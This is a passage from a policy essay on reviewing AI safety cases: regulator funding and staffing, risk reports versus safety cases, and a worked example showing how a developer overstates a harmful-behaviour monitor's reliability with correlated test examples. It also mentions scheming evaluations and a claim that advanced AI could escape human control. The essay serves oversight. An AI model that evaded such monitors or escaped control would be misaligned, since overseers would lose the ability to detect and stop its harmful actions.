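In the United States, the alternative is to persuade Congress every year. IFP estimated that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do all the work the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. The four main areas of that work come to $52 million, and none of them is reviewing safety cases, so the reviewers would mostly be an extra cost. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment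 to provide that much.

NIST, the centre's parent body, has few staff and little money to spare. CyberScoop reported that it had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office last year. Its information technology laboratory lost about 89 staff in a year, nearly a quarter of the total, which left it with 289. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million (NIST, 2026), but IFP notes that it would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million.

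### Secondments

Borrowing staff is the fastest option. American agencies can lend staff to each other, and a separate scheme lets universities and some nonprofits send people to the government temporarily. Kratsios spoke of recruiting talented people for "tours of duty". Temporary posts suit researchers who would not leave their careers permanently, and they bring in knowledge of the newest models.

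IFP considers such loans piecemeal and insufficient even for a limited version of the centre costing $26 million a year. The turnover calculation suggests a reason, since reviewers on two-year tours lose a quarter of their capacity to settling in. Secondments from developers also create a conflict of interest. Someone who plans to return to OpenAI should not review its cases, and might not be neutral about its competitors' cases either. Staff seconded from developers could instead train permanent staff, write realistic practice cases and explain how their company's testing tools work. Biologists and cyber specialists from other government agencies do not have this conflict and could join individual reviews.

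### Retraining safety engineers

Older industries employ many people who already know how to analyse hazards, build arguments and say no to a project manager, all of which are hard to teach. Within months, a retrained engineer from one of these industries could probably lead the parts of a review that deal with scope, organisation and emergency procedures, because these resemble the same parts of a rail or nuclear safety case.

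The evidence that retraining safety engineers works is still mostly indirect. Some have moved to self-driving cars, which also use machine learning, but a car has one main purpose and engineers can list many of its hazards. Feakins and colleagues' treatment of the scheming results suggests that knowledge of assurance is not enough to judge how far to trust an AI test. Engineers would need practice at running evaluations and seeing them fail, perhaps for six months alongside an experienced evaluator. Rail and nuclear power employers would also lose people they need.

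### Teaching assurance to AI researchers

AI researchers need less time to learn the basics of assurance, which are not very mathematical. A course of two or three weeks could cover hazard logs, notations, side claims and defeaters, with the last week spent looking for flaws in a real or invented safety case. York already has people who could teach the course to researchers in the fellowships. METR's staff learned to review risk reports largely by reviewing them, and they found gaps in Anthropic's arguments that had little to do with the details of any model. Their experience is encouraging, but they may be unusually good at this work.

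A short course can't provide a safety engineer's experience of accidents, or the patience to work through 30 routine claims when a more interesting one looks wrong. Regulators should therefore have safety engineers and AI researchers review cases in pairs. Each would cover some of the other's weaknesses from the first day, and after three or four cases at least one of them might be able to lead a review and train the next pair. The regulator's first budget should include the cost of paying two people, for the first year, to do a job that one might later do alone.

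## Using safety cases before the capacity is complete

Training the first reviewers will take a year or more, and developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. If eight developers each release six models a year, they will make nearly 100 release decisions in the two years before a new regulator has experienced staff. Boards and officials will often receive a document called a safety case, and they need to know how far to trust it.

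### Writing safety cases before relying on them

Buhl and colleagues advise developers to start writing safety cases now, because people will probably have to write them to work out good methods. But they advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until those methods are more robust, and to be wary until reviewers have enough capacity. They warn that if these problems remain, it may be inadvisable to use safety cases at all, because the conclusions could be unreliable and people could trust them too much.

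In the same paper, Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers commit to deploying no future generation of models until a safety case has passed internal review. This seems to conflict with the advice above, because it would make a company rely heavily on safety cases. The two recommendations are compatible if a company requires a convincing safety case before release but doesn't treat it as sufficient.

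Decision-makers can learn much more from an inexperienced reviewer's objection to a safety case than from the same reviewer's approval. Suppose 30% of safety cases have a serious flaw, and the reviewer notices 40% of those flaws and wrongly objects to 5% of sound cases. An objection then raises the chance that the case is seriously flawed from 30% to 77%, while an approval lowers it only to 21%.

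Governments may wait for good reviewers before they use safety cases, while reviewers need safety cases to learn from. Buhl and colleagues' plan partly avoids this problem, because developers can write cases without an outside reviewer and a small advisory body can learn by commenting on them. But a developer has little reason to assign its best people to a document that cannot affect a release, so the reviewers may practise on careless work. Legislators also have little reason to pay for dozens of reviewers whose advice companies can ignore.

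Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could expand their powers only if there is evidence that future models pose serious risk. This is flexible, but in older industries that evidence often came from an accident. Expanding the powers on a date fixed in law would be safer, since even fairly inexperienced reviewers can make good use of the power to refuse a safety case if developers can appeal quickly. The reviewers' approval should carry more weight only after they have found most of the serious errors planted in test cases.

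In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) made a broader argument for starting early, based on "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach certain capabilities. He thought that mature risk management for AI could take decades, which is too long either to halt development or to leave it unrestricted. He therefore argued that companies should publish rough commitments, try them out and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He suggested that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions.

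The argument applies to safety cases, with two complications. First, a company can label an if-then commitment as preliminary without misleading anyone, but a safety case concludes that a system is safe enough, and readers may remember the conclusion and forget that the method was experimental. Second, companies improve products quickly because customers complain about faults within days, whereas a flawed safety argument may cause no visible trouble until there is a disaster. Reviewers therefore have to look for the flaws by attacking the argument and comparing it with incident reports. Without this review, a company could revise its safety cases every month and only make them more convenient for itself.

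Karnofsky noted that governments cannot revise laws as easily as companies can revise policies, because every change is a new political fight. He suggested, among other things, an institute that can hire qualified people but has limited powers, such as publishing advice. Politicians could give it more power later if it earned credibility. This is close to the advisory stage that Buhl and colleagues recommend. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which published his essay, disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. AI companies would probably prefer a regulator with limited powers, so it helps that researchers without this connection reached a similar view.

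### Specific rules or safety cases

A regulator could instead tell developers exactly which tests and safeguards to use. Writing such rules takes a lot of expertise, because the regulator has to know which precautions make a system safe, but inspectors can then check compliance fairly easily. With safety cases, the regulator can start by describing an adequate case, but it needs experts to review every case. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the regulator's capacity does not clearly favour either approach.

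When an understaffed regulator writes a bad rule, outsiders can criticise it because it is public. If the regulator accepts a bad safety case, nobody else may notice, because the document is probably confidential. However, a bad rule affects every developer and can take years to change.

The main obstacle to detailed rules for frontier AI is still that nobody knows what they should require. Rules would also give developers little incentive to find better precautions than those required. Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether companies would find rules or safety cases easier to exploit. Companies could use loopholes in rules or persuade reviewers to accept weak arguments in safety cases.

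The offshore industry's experience suggests that safety cases can remain hard to review even after decades of use. The Hazards Forum, a British engineering safety group, says that offshore cases are now 400 to 800 pages long and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. It also says that different inspectors can reach different conclusions about the same installation, and it recommends standard assessment methods so that a regulator doesn't have to learn a new one for each case. The group is taking the operators' side here, but its point about consistency matters for AI, where reviewers agree even less on methods.

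Regulators can combine safety cases with rules. They could already make rules about how developers keep logs, identify model versions and count related test prompts, since these rules do not depend on knowing how to make a model safe. Buhl and colleagues also suggest using rules for better-understood risks, and gradually replacing safety cases with rules as the frontier advances.

Suppose that five developers support the same claim in the same way, reviewers accept it each time, and a year of use reveals no problem. The regulator could then turn the method into a rule for models of similar capability. If reviewing the claim took 200 hours per case and checking compliance takes 20, the rule would save 8,640 hours across 48 cases a year, the work of nearly six reviewers. Even if three people needed a year to write the rule, it would save that much time in about six months. Smaller developers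 that later reached the same level of capability could follow the rule without hiring a team to write safety cases.

The rule should stop applying once models exceed the capability level for which reviewers accepted the method, because a safeguard that works on one model may fail on a stronger one. Developers should also be free to use another method if they can show in a safety case that it is at least as safe.

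### Greenblatt's argument for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt thinks that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case damages researchers' judgement because they have to argue that a model is safe. Leveson made much the same criticism of safety cases in engineering, but Greenblatt adds that an AI company would very likely go ahead with a model even if its staff could not write a good case. The staff would therefore be defending a decision that managers had effectively already made, and would be under pressure to make the company look good. He also expects employees to be less likely to look for evidence of danger.

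Greenblatt wants companies to publish risk reports instead. These would bring together all the significant evidence about present and near-future risk, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and dangers the company cannot rule out. Readers should be able to estimate the risk from a report even if it draws no conclusion. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and the redactions, and ideally would write the report themselves. Greenblatt thinks sharing the evidence is more useful than arguing for one conclusion because people disagree so much about the risks of powerful AI.

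The main objection to risk reports is that they might let developers escape the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. Greenblatt, who raises the objection himself, agrees that the burden should be on developers. Evidence will be scarce, and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it, so "no compelling evidence of risk" could sound like permission to continue, while "the company cannot show that this is safe" sounds more like a reason to stop.

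He answers that, in practice, companies would write bad safety cases and few people would take strong action over a poorly made argument. He still thinks developers should say when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and plausibly should also try to write a safety case and include it in the risk report for others to criticise.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers such evidence. They are partly right, since a hazard log kept from the design stage would contain much of what Greenblatt wants to see. But they wrongly describe him as rejecting safety cases altogether. He objects mainly to making them the focus of what companies disclose.

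Whether a risk report or a safety case is better depends largely on whether anyone can stop the release. If nobody can, a developer's conclusion that its model is safe does little but pressure the authors, so a risk report is better. Once a regulator has to accept or refuse each release, a safety case is better because it commits the developer to a claim that reviewers can test. Developers can begin with risk reports and reuse the evidence in safety cases later. Greenblatt also wants companies to start practising now, through pilots in which they might at first control what outsiders can publish.

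Neither document will do much to change a careless company. The developers most willing to write an honest safety case are probably the ones that need it least, and caution can put even them at a disadvantage. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Writing on OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A law could make every developer submit a safety case, but a careless developer could hire consultants to write something plausible. Until there are reviewers who can tell such a document from an honest safety case, simple rules that inspectors can check would probably do more to restrain careless companies.

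Safety cases also take up the time of scarce experts. If three researchers spend four months on a case for a model that everyone agrees is weak, the field loses a year of one person's work on better safeguards. This is a strong objection to requiring full cases for every model, but a weaker one to requiring them for the few most dangerous releases. The Hazards Forum thinks one line of justification should be enough for a sufficiently low risk, and AI regulators could allow similarly short cases for minor updates. Developers should also favour tests that would help them make a model safer even if nobody read the safety case.

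### One release at three levels of capacity

Suppose a developer wants to let any paying customer run a new model unattended for days at a time. The model is too capable for an inability argument, so the safety case depends on a monitor meant to detect harmful behaviour. The developer claims that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 serious violations, citing a test in which it caught all 300 examples.

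Those examples are ten versions each of 30 scenarios. If the monitor catches either all ten versions of a scenario or none of them, the test is equivalent to 30 independent trials, and the result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 10.

Without a competent reviewer, the company's board is unlikely to notice this. It should therefore choose a release that would be acceptable even if the claim about the monitor were false. For example, it could let a few known customers use the model for short tasks on isolated systems, with a person approving every important action. The safety case is still useful because it lists the assumptions that somebody needs to check. If its authors cannot complete the argument, the board should refuse the release.

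An advisory reviewer could discover the mistake by asking how the authors wrote the examples, but could not run a new test or stop the release. The reviewer's advice might justify letting a few hundred vetted customers use the model if staff watch the results closely and can quickly withdraw access. It would not justify a general release, because the reviewer has checked only the developer's account of the test and may have missed other flaws. If the developer rejects the advice, it should have to give its reasons in writing.

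A reviewer with access and authority could write 300 substantively different examples and keep them secret from the developer. If the monitor missed six, the observed miss rate would be 2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 4%, so the reviewer should refuse the case. The developer could improve the monitor and apply again, or block the most dangerous actions so that the monitor's misses would do less harm. The reviewer could then accept a revised case for a general release and set a date when the approval expires.

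The earlier assumptions, that 30% of cases are seriously flawed and that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound ones, give a rough idea of how much an approval is worth at each level:

| Capacity | Share of serious flaws found | Chance that an approved case is seriously flawed | What the case may justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competent reviewer | None | 30% | Only a release that would be acceptable if the main claim were false |
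| Advisory reviewer | 40% | 21% | A limited release that the company can quickly reverse |
| Reviewer with access and authority | 90% | 4% | A general release for a fixed period, if a missed flaw could not cause a catastrophe |

Even 4% is too high if the flaw could lead to mass deaths. A second review of the same quality would reduce it to about 0.5%, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. For the most dangerous models, the developer also needs safeguards that would limit the harm if the reviewers were wrong.

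### When nobody can write an adequate case

Buhl and colleagues say that sufficiently advanced systems should not be deployed until an adequate safety case is possible. They accept that, in theory, someone might have good reasons for confidence that are hard to write down, but they find this difficult to imagine in practice. Even then, a decision-maker should not rely on such reasons, because no reviewer could check them.

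A developer that cannot defend general release may still be able to defend a narrower use. Buhl and colleagues expect that some future safety cases may have to cover particular applications instead of general release. OpenAI has restricted its frontier models in a similar way during training, by cutting them off from the live internet. If a developer cannot defend even restricted use by its own staff, it should keep using an earlier model instead.

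Waiting often has little downside. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz pointed out that less than a month had passed since the previous version and thought people could skip a version. Holding back a much better model is harder, especially when a competitor is about to release its own.

In that situation, a developer may argue that stopping would let a less careful company take the lead. This could be true, but a worse alternative does not make the model safe enough. The developer should say openly that it cannot make an adequate safety case and explain why it wants to proceed anyway. A government should then decide, because the developer profits from going ahead and cannot restrain its competitors. If no government has the power to decide, the developer's board should refuse the release and share its evidence with governments and other developers.

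OpenAI's leaders say that society should decide how far AI may surpass people. According to InfoCom, they also think that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, it may be impossible to write an adequate safety case for some systems, however many reviewers a government trains.

A developer may also discover that the safety case for a model already in use no longer holds. By then, businesses may depend on the model, and managers will be reluctant to withdraw it. Before releasing the model, the developer should therefore prepare a restricted version, perhaps with fewer tools and no unattended work, and write a separate safety case for it. Customers could then keep a basic service while the developer tried to repair the original safety case.
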